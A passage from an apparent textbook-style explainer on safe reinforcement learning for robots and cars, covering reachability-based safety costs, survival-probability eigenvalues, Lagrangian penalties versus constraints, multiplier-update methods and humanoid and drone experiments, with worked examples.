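This is the braking margin h, so the reachability value of the plain gap is a valid safety margin even though the gap itself is not. If the cart coasts towards the obstacle at 2 m/s, a cost on V starts when the cart is 1.0 m away, half a second before contact.

Reachability values don't accumulate over time, so a trip with one brief dip to −0.1 has the same value as a trip that stays at −0.1 for a minute. They also depend on how bad disturbances are, not how likely, so a failure that happens one time in a million counts as much as an equally severe one that happens half the time.

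For the cart, the formula follows from school physics. For a real car, someone has to compute V numerically, and a grid over six or more state variables quickly becomes too large. Learning V from data is the alternative, but repeated backups of the equation above are not guaranteed to converge to a single answer. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, therefore use a discounted form:

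V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), maxₐ min V(s′) }

Each backup now multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in ordinary value iteration. However, the discounted equation slightly overestimates safety near the boundary, because the current margin always receives a little weight. If the cart is 0.97 m away at 2 m/s, it will overrun by 3 cm, but with γ = 0.99 and a step every 0.1 s its discounted value is about +0.008 m, so the equation counts it as safe.

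### A car swerving on a slippery road

Jiang and colleagues tested a reachability-based cost in a simulation where a car must swerve around a stationary obstacle on a road about as slippery as packed snow (friction coefficient 0.3). The obstacle stood at the 40 m mark, and a car needs about 38 m to stop from 15 m/s on such a surface. A sharp swerve may avoid the obstacle but make the car spin. Their g therefore combines the distance between the car and the obstacle, both modelled as rectangles, with a measure of how close the car is to losing stability.

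Five professional drivers made more than 300 avoidance runs in a production car to provide data for learning V. Mirroring and shifting the recordings gave about 4.4 million transitions, and about 35 per cent of the trajectories were collisions, a much larger share than ordinary driving would provide. The theory assumes the worst possible disturbance at each step, but the training target uses the recorded next state, so the learned V reflects typical disturbances more than extreme ones.

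The safety cost is zero while V is zero or more, rises as V becomes negative, and stops at 1. A constrained learner then trained a steering policy in simulation with a limit of 1.0 on the expected discounted cost. For comparison, another policy trained in the same way with a cost based on the current g instead of V. Jiang and colleagues treat negative values as safe, so the margins here have the opposite sign:

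| | Cost based on V | Cost based on current g |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without a collision | 100% | 100% |
| Runs that reached the target | 100% | 70% |
| Smallest reachability margin | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| Average steering angle | 0.093 rad | 0.103 rad |

There were no collisions without the reachability cost, so adding it could not reduce them. Recovery afterwards did improve, when the car had to return to its lane without leaving the road or turning too far. The results are averages over ten random seeds. If each seed contributed one run, the comparison is ten successes against seven, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The margin in the third row also favours the first policy, because that policy was trained on the function used to measure the margin.

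In tests on a real car at about 15 m/s, with electronic stability control switched off, the car's sideways speed peaked at 0.67 m/s under the trained policy and 1.24 m/s under a conventional planner and controller. Its turning rate peaked at 15.5 degrees per second under the policy, compared with 32.1, and its largest steering angle was less than half as big. These figures seem to come from one run of each method. They show that the policy can work outside the simulator, but not how much of the improvement comes from the reachability cost, because the conventional system also differs in every other respect.

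If V is accurate, a car with a negative V may be unable to avoid a violation, so even a brief period of negative V is serious. Suppose a car that can't avoid a crash spends the first 20 steps of an episode at full cost before impact. Its discounted cost is about 18, so an average limit of 1.0 would permit this on one trip in 18. A forward-looking cost gives earlier warning, but the constraint still limits only its average.

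### How fast the chance of staying safe runs out

A robot that works all day has no natural episode over which to state a chance constraint. If it has even a tiny chance of failing at every step, its probability of staying safe forever is zero, however well it is designed. In *EigenSafe*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) instead measure how quickly the probability of staying safe falls over time.

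Let Z(t, s) be the probability that a robot starting in state s is still safe after t steps under a given policy. It starts at 1 in every safe state, and for longer horizons

Z(t + 1, s) = E[ Z(t, s′) ]

where s′ is the next state and Z is zero after a failure. Each extra step applies the same linear operation. When such an operation repeats many times, one pattern comes to dominate, as in the repeated multiplication of a vector by a matrix:

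Z(t, s) ≈ k φ(s) qᵗ

Here k is a constant, and q is the largest eigenvalue of the operation. It describes the policy as a whole and equals the fraction of the survival probability that remains after each further step. The function φ(s) compares starting states, with higher values for safer ones.

Suppose a warehouse robot is in either a clear aisle or a crowded one. At each step in the clear aisle, it stays with probability 0.9 and enters the crowded one with probability 0.1. At each step in the crowded aisle, it moves to the clear one with probability 0.5, stays with probability 0.4, and hits something with probability 0.1. Then q is 0.985, and φ in the crowded aisle is 85 per cent of its value in the clear one. The probability that the robot is still safe after 100 steps is 23.5 per cent if it started in the clear aisle and 20.1 per cent if it started in the crowded one. Each further step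 reduces both probabilities by about 1.5 per cent of their current value.

Jang and colleagues illustrate the same behavior on a small grid, where the robot moves in its intended direction 60 per cent of the time. The survival curves from three starting cells have different heights but converge to the same rate of decline. For larger problems, they train a neural network to learn q and φ from recorded trajectories, without a model of the robot. They use the result to constrain learning in simulated tasks, and report safety and performance comparable to recent methods. They also use it on a UR3 arm preparing food, to choose sufficiently safe actions from several that a policy proposes.

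To stay safe for 500 steps with 95 per cent probability from a typical starting state, a robot needs a q of about 0.9999. At ten steps a second, a robot with q = 0.999 has an even chance of failing within 70 seconds.

The approximation holds for long horizons and assumes that the robot can reach any safe state from any other. A single delivery doesn't fit this assumption. If the coarse cart stops at the unloading point and stays there, it is safe from then on, so q is 1, its maximum, even though one brake command in ten fails. Only φ reflects the risk of collision. Its values exactly equal the cart's chances of arriving without a collision, which are 1 for the stopped cart, 0.9 at a gap of 0.25 m and a speed of 1 m/s, and 0.81 at 1.0 m and 2 m/s.

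## Can a penalty do the work of a constraint?

A constrained MDP keeps cost apart from reward, but the most common way to solve one puts them back together. The *Lagrangian* subtracts a charge for exceeding the limit ℓ from the return:

L(π, λ) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] − λ ( E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] − ℓ )

The Lagrange multiplier λ is zero or positive, and it sets the price of one unit of cost in units of reward. If reward and cost have the same discount factor, the two sums combine:

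L(π, λ) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − λc(sₜ, aₜ) ) ] + λℓ

For a fixed λ, the last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The rest is the return of an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. If c is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, λ is a collision penalty, and any standard learning algorithm can solve the problem.

The learner's objective no longer includes the limit ℓ. The trained robot stays within that limit only if someone finds the right λ, and sometimes no λ is enough.

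### Two routes

Suppose a robot can take a fast route, with an average return of 10 and a 10 per cent risk of collision, or a slow route, with an average return of 6 and no risk. The designer allows a risk of at most 5 per cent. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its average return is 6 + 4p and its risk is 0.1p. The best permitted choice is p = 0.5, which gives an average return of 8.

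With a collision penalty of λ instead of the limit, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.1λ:

| Penalty λ | Fast route | Slow route | Best policy | Collision risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | Always fast | 10% |
| 39 | 6.1 | 6 | Always fast | 10% |
| 40 | 6 | 6 | Any mixture | 0 to 10% |
| 41 | 5.9 | 6 | Always slow | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 6 | Always slow | 0 |

At a penalty of 40 the routes tie, so an even split scores no better than any other. Changing the limit to 2 or 8 per cent wouldn't change this critical penalty, which depends only on how much return the fast route gains per unit of risk. A designer who wants no collisions at all has an easier job, since any penalty above 40 is enough.

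Penalties work better when the robot has intermediate choices. Suppose it can pick any speed, and a risk of q gives a return of 6 + 4√(10q), for q up to 0.1. The endpoints are the same as before, but each extra bit of risk now adds less return than the last. A penalty of 28.3 then produces a risk of 5 per cent without any randomness. The designer still has to choose the right penalty, because a penalty of 40 gives a risk of 2.5 per cent and a penalty of 20 gives 10 per cent.

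### The case for equivalence

For any λ, the best value of the Lagrangian is at least as high as the best return within the limit, because the penalty term never lowers the value of a policy that respects the limit. In the two-route example, this upper bound is 10 at λ = 0, 8.5 at λ = 30, 8 at λ = 40 and 8.5 again at λ = 50. The lowest bound, 8, equals the best return within the limit.

The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest bound and the constrained optimum. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove that this gap is zero when the constraints are limits on expected discounted totals. They assume that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy meets every limit with room to spare.

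This isn't obvious, because the return is not a concave function of the policy, and problems without that property often have a gap. The proof describes a policy by how often it visits each combination of state and action:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Return and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, and for any two policies there is a third whose frequencies are the average of theirs. So if the best return is 6 under one limit and 10 under another, it is at least 8 under the limit halfway between them. The graph of the best return against the limit is therefore concave, which means that at any chosen limit a straight line can touch it from above, and the slope of that line is λ.

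A neural network can only approximate policies. If it can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the frequencies differ by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total, so a more flexible network reduces the loss.

Paternain and colleagues conclude that penalties and constraints describe the same set of trade-offs, but warn that finding the weight for a given limit can be as hard as the learning problem. The equivalence also depends on having a single transition model. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the duality gap is positive when the designer knows only a range for a transition probability, and vanishes when the range shrinks to one value.

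### The case against

A later paper by the same four researchers, *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), shows that a zero gap doesn't always help to find the policy. Its example is a monitoring task with three places, called here a base and two rooms. From the base, the robot must go to one of the rooms. From a room, it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each room, and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability meets these requirements exactly.

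No choice of weights in the reward singles out the right policy. Suppose the reward gives 1 point per step at the base, λ₁ in the first room and λ₂ in the second. If both weights are below 1, the best policy spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the rooms. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the robot never leaves the first room. If both weights are 1, every policy earns one point per step, including one that stays in the first room forever.

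The two results are compatible. The constrained optimum always maximises the Lagrangian at the best λ, which is why the values agree, but other policies may tie with it and break the limit. Ties are unavoidable when the constrained optimum must be random, because an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. If only one policy maximises the Lagrangian, as in the example with adjustable speed, the penalty recovers the constrained optimum.

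Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the monitoring problem by adding the multipliers to the state and updating them while the robot works. Each room's multiplier grows while the robot has spent too little time there, so it records the shortfall and eventually causes the robot to go there. They prove that the long-run averages then meet every requirement, and that the return is close to optimal if the updates are small. In a simulation with four regions that needed 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the robot's time, the robot met all four requirements in all 100 test runs.

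### Choosing the risky route by coin toss

In the essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári calls the idea that the best multiplier turns a constrained MDP into an ordinary one the "scalarization fallacy". Rich Sutton's reward hypothesis is that maximising the expected sum of a single reward can express every goal, which Szepesvári finds too limiting for problems with constraints. Szepesvári's argument assumes that the states and actions stay the same, though, and the monitoring robot shows how much enlarging the state can achieve.

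Szepesvári also asks whether people would accept a machine that makes decisions at random, and mentions self-driving cars. Recording the random numbers makes a decision reproducible, but the operator still has to explain to an injured person why the robot took the risky route that day. A person near the fast route faces a risk of 10 per cent, even though the average over all trips is 5 per cent.

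Averaging is easier to defend when only the total matters, as with motor wear. If a 10 per cent risk is too high for any one trip, the designer should limit the risk of each route separately, which leaves only the slow one. Replacing the coin toss with a fixed schedule, such as taking the fast route on every second trip, removes the randomness from the choice of route but doesn't change the risk of each fast trip.

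Without randomness or a schedule, the robot must always take the slow route, and its return falls from 8 to 6. If the limit were 9.9 per cent, the mixture would earn 9.96, and the fixed rule would still earn only 6. Szepesvári shows that this loss can be as large as the difference between the best and the worst policy.

The loss is often smaller in tasks with many decisions, because an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most as many states as there are constraints. But finding a good fixed rule can be much harder than finding a good randomised one. If the designer allows random choices and knows the transition model, they can use the visit frequencies to write the problem as a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. With only fixed rules and two or more limits, even checking whether any rule meets them all is NP-hard. The proof converts the puzzle of finding a round trip that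 visits every place on a map exactly once into such a check.

A constraint can also make the best action in a state depend on how often the robot starts elsewhere, which never happens in an ordinary MDP. Suppose half of the robot's trips start where the only route is safe. The robot can then take the fast route on all the remaining trips and still average 5 per cent.

### Adjusting the multiplier during training

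Most algorithms learn λ along with the policy. After each round of training, they measure the average cost J_C and update the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − ℓ))

The penalty weight λ rises while the robot's risk exceeds the limit and falls while it is below. With η = 100 in the two-route example, λ starts at 0 and rises by 5 per update, so the robot takes the fast route, at twice the permitted risk, until λ reaches 40. After that, the best route changes each time λ crosses 40. The long-run average risk meets the limit, but once training stops, the robot always takes whichever route was best at that moment.

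Real learners also take time to change their policies. In one of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' runs of the monitoring task, a multiplier crossed the critical value at about update 382,000, but the policy didn't switch until about update 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in between, which made the violation larger.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the oscillation with control theory. The update adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control. The multiplier rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. By then it is too high and drives the cost well below the limit. They add a term proportional to the current excess and another that reacts when the cost is rising. On a simulated four-legged robot, this damped the oscillations and greatly reduced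 violations.

Later evidence for the remedy is mixed. *Saute RL* (2022), which introduced the method of carrying the remaining budget in the state, found no significant difference between the two kinds of update, even after considerable tuning. In its test with a simulated car, the average safety cost during training was lower with the extra terms than with the plain update (13.7 against 16.7), but the worst 1 per cent of episodes had safety costs of at least 83 with the extra terms, against at least 64 without them.

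Researchers also disagree about whether the multiplier or the policy should change faster. Convergence proofs usually update the multiplier more slowly. Szepesvári argues that this can't work when the best policy mixes actions, and simulates a problem with two actions where the best policy picks each half the time. The policy kept swinging between the two actions when the multiplier was slow, but settled at one half, after many oscillations, when the multiplier was fast and the policy slow.

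A changing multiplier can also make a value network's estimates wrong. Suppose a state has an expected future reward of 8 and an expected future cost of 0.05. Its combined value is 6 when the multiplier λ is 40 and 5.5 when λ is 50, so a network trained on the combined value is out of date after every update to λ. *Why Dedicated Critics* proves that this causes a bias. Separate networks for the reward and each cost avoid this bias, and in the paper's simulations of a power grid, only they met the constraints.

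### Constrained policy optimisation

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a method, CPO, that solves a small constrained problem at each update. It looks for the policy with the highest estimated return among those that stay close to the current policy and have an estimated cost within the limit. This calculation produces a new multiplier each time, so CPO doesn't carry one over from the previous update. If no nearby policy meets the limit, the update leaves out the reward and only reduces the cost.

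In the two-route example, CPO could raise the probability of the fast route in small steps and stop at one half, because it checks the cost directly.

The estimates are accurate only near the current policy, so the new policy may exceed the limit. Achiam and colleagues prove that its cost is at most

ℓ + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

where δ limits how far the policy may move in one update. The quantity ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is 1,400ε. Even if ε is only 0.01, the bound allows an excess of 14, which is no use for a limit on collisions.

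In practice, CPO did much better than this. In simulations with a point-like robot, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid, it kept the cost close to the limit through most of training, while a learned multiplier often over- or under-corrected. With the learned multiplier, the ant stayed roughly within its limit until about update 350, when it learned to run and its cost jumped faster than the multiplier could rise. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point robot safe but could greatly reduce its return.

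Achiam and colleagues also tried fixed penalties on the ant, which earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. With a penalty of 1, it violated the zone constraint by a wide margin, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn reward.

However, CPO has not replaced learned multipliers. Stooke and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison on Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better, and these methods are much easier to program.

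### How much the multiplier and the limit matter

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on eight simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In four tasks a robot had to navigate around hazards, and in the other four a walking or running robot had to respect a speed limit. They trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, and with two rules that updated the multiplier automatically, one plain and one with a proportional term. With ten random seeds per setting, this took 2,480 training runs.

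The multiplier that met a given limit varied widely between tasks, and so did the effect of changing the limit. In these results for two navigation tasks, each cell gives the return and then the cost:

| Task and cost limit | Best fixed multiplier | Plain update | With proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, limit 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| Goal, limit 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
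| Circle, limit 10 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 |
| Circle, limit 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |

With a fixed multiplier, raising the limit from 10 to 25 quadrupled the return in the Goal task but added only 4 per cent in the Circle task. An algorithm that looks good at one limit may therefore look poor at another, and Spoor and colleagues recommend testing several limits.

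No method was consistently best. Across the 16 combinations of task and limit, the average cost was within the limit 12 times with the plain update and 9 times with each of the others. The proportional version had only one setting, so more tuning might have helped it. Individual runs also varied around these averages. In the Goal task with a limit of 10, the plain update's average cost was 9.1 with a standard deviation of 2.5, so some of the ten robots probably exceeded the limit.

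One result doesn't fit the theory. For a hopping robot, the return rose steeply as the permitted cost increased to about 25, then slowly, then steeply again above 300. If training had found the best policies, the curve could not have become steeper again, because mixing low-cost and high-cost policies would have given higher returns at the costs in between. Training probably missed better policies at those intermediate costs, although noise between seeds may explain part of the pattern.

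### A humanoid and a drone

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, compares a penalty with several constrained methods on a robot task. Their own method has no penalty weight. It takes the update that a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), proposes for the network's parameters, and changes it as little as possible so that

αV + ∇V · ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

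Here ξ is the direction of the update, V is the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit, and α and β are positive constants. If PPO's update already meets the condition, it is used unchanged. The method resembles the safety filter for robot commands, but it filters training updates. If the estimates are exact and the step size h is small enough, any excess shrinks by at least a fraction αh per update, and a policy within the limit stays within it.

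They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid on three tasks, with a separate policy for each that chose joint positions 50 times a second. The safe sets were:

| Task | Safe set |
|---|---|
| Walking | Base of the body at least 0.67 m high, sideways lean within 20°, forward or backward lean within 29°, centre of pressure between the feet's contact points |
| Squatting | Base at least 0.4 m high |
| Crawling | Base and head at most 0.2 m high |
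| Drone flight | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and the edge of the arena |

The drone was a small Crazyflie that had to hover at a target that moved every 5 seconds. All four tasks included a comparison with PPO over five random seeds. For the humanoid, plain PPO ignored the safe set. For the drone, PPO was penalized for entering the safety margin, for being on course to enter it within half a second, and for crashing.

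With the new method, the humanoid learned to squat and crawl while respecting the height limits, which it didn't do with plain PPO. In walking, violations were much rarer and the final reward was about the same. The drone kept a low violation rate throughout training with a similar return, while PPO raised return by allowing more violations. Larger penalties made the drone's PPO training unstable, although Mestres and colleagues accept that more careful tuning might have improved its safety.

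Only the squatting task included a wider comparison, with CPO, PPO with a learned multiplier, and PPO with several fixed penalties. The new method was safer than both CPO and the learned multiplier, and it earned more reward than CPO and very similar reward to the learned multiplier. But PPO with a well-chosen fixed penalty roughly matched it on both safety and performance. Mestres and colleagues argue that the right penalty weight depends heavily on the task and that nobody knows how to choose it in advance. Their squatting experiment can't establish this by itself, but it agrees with what Spoor and colleagues found across eight tasks.

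The main advantage of the constrained method is therefore that it needs less searching for settings. It still has settings to choose, though, and α was 5,000 times larger for the drone (0.1) than for the humanoid (0.00002). Mestres and colleagues say the settings needed little tuning for the drone. They report the comparisons as training curves, so exact differences are hard to state. The policies also ran on the real robots without further training, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles, but the paper gives no failure rates for these trials.

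Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs require small steps and a minimum number of simulated episodes per update, and that their experiments met neither condition. The required number of episodes grows with the size of the network. For the squatting policy, it would exceed 5 million even if the tolerated error were as large as the largest possible component of the gradient. The experiment used 4,096 simulated robots in parallel.

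The proofs also allow for biased estimates, but nobody has a tight bound on the bias here. One likely source of bias is that the program sums the humanoid's squatting costs over at most 24 steps (about half a second) at a time, while an episode lasts 500 steps. In the crawling task, the height limit also tightened from 0.3 to 0.2 m during training, a change the analysis doesn't directly cover.

Even if all the conditions held, the guarantee for squatting would be weak. With α = 0.00002 and h = 0.5, the guaranteed reduction in any initial excess is one part in 100,000 per update, or about 6 per cent over the roughly 6,000 updates of training. The robot became safe much faster than that, so the proof explains little of its success. For the drone, the excess halves every 46 updates under the same formula.
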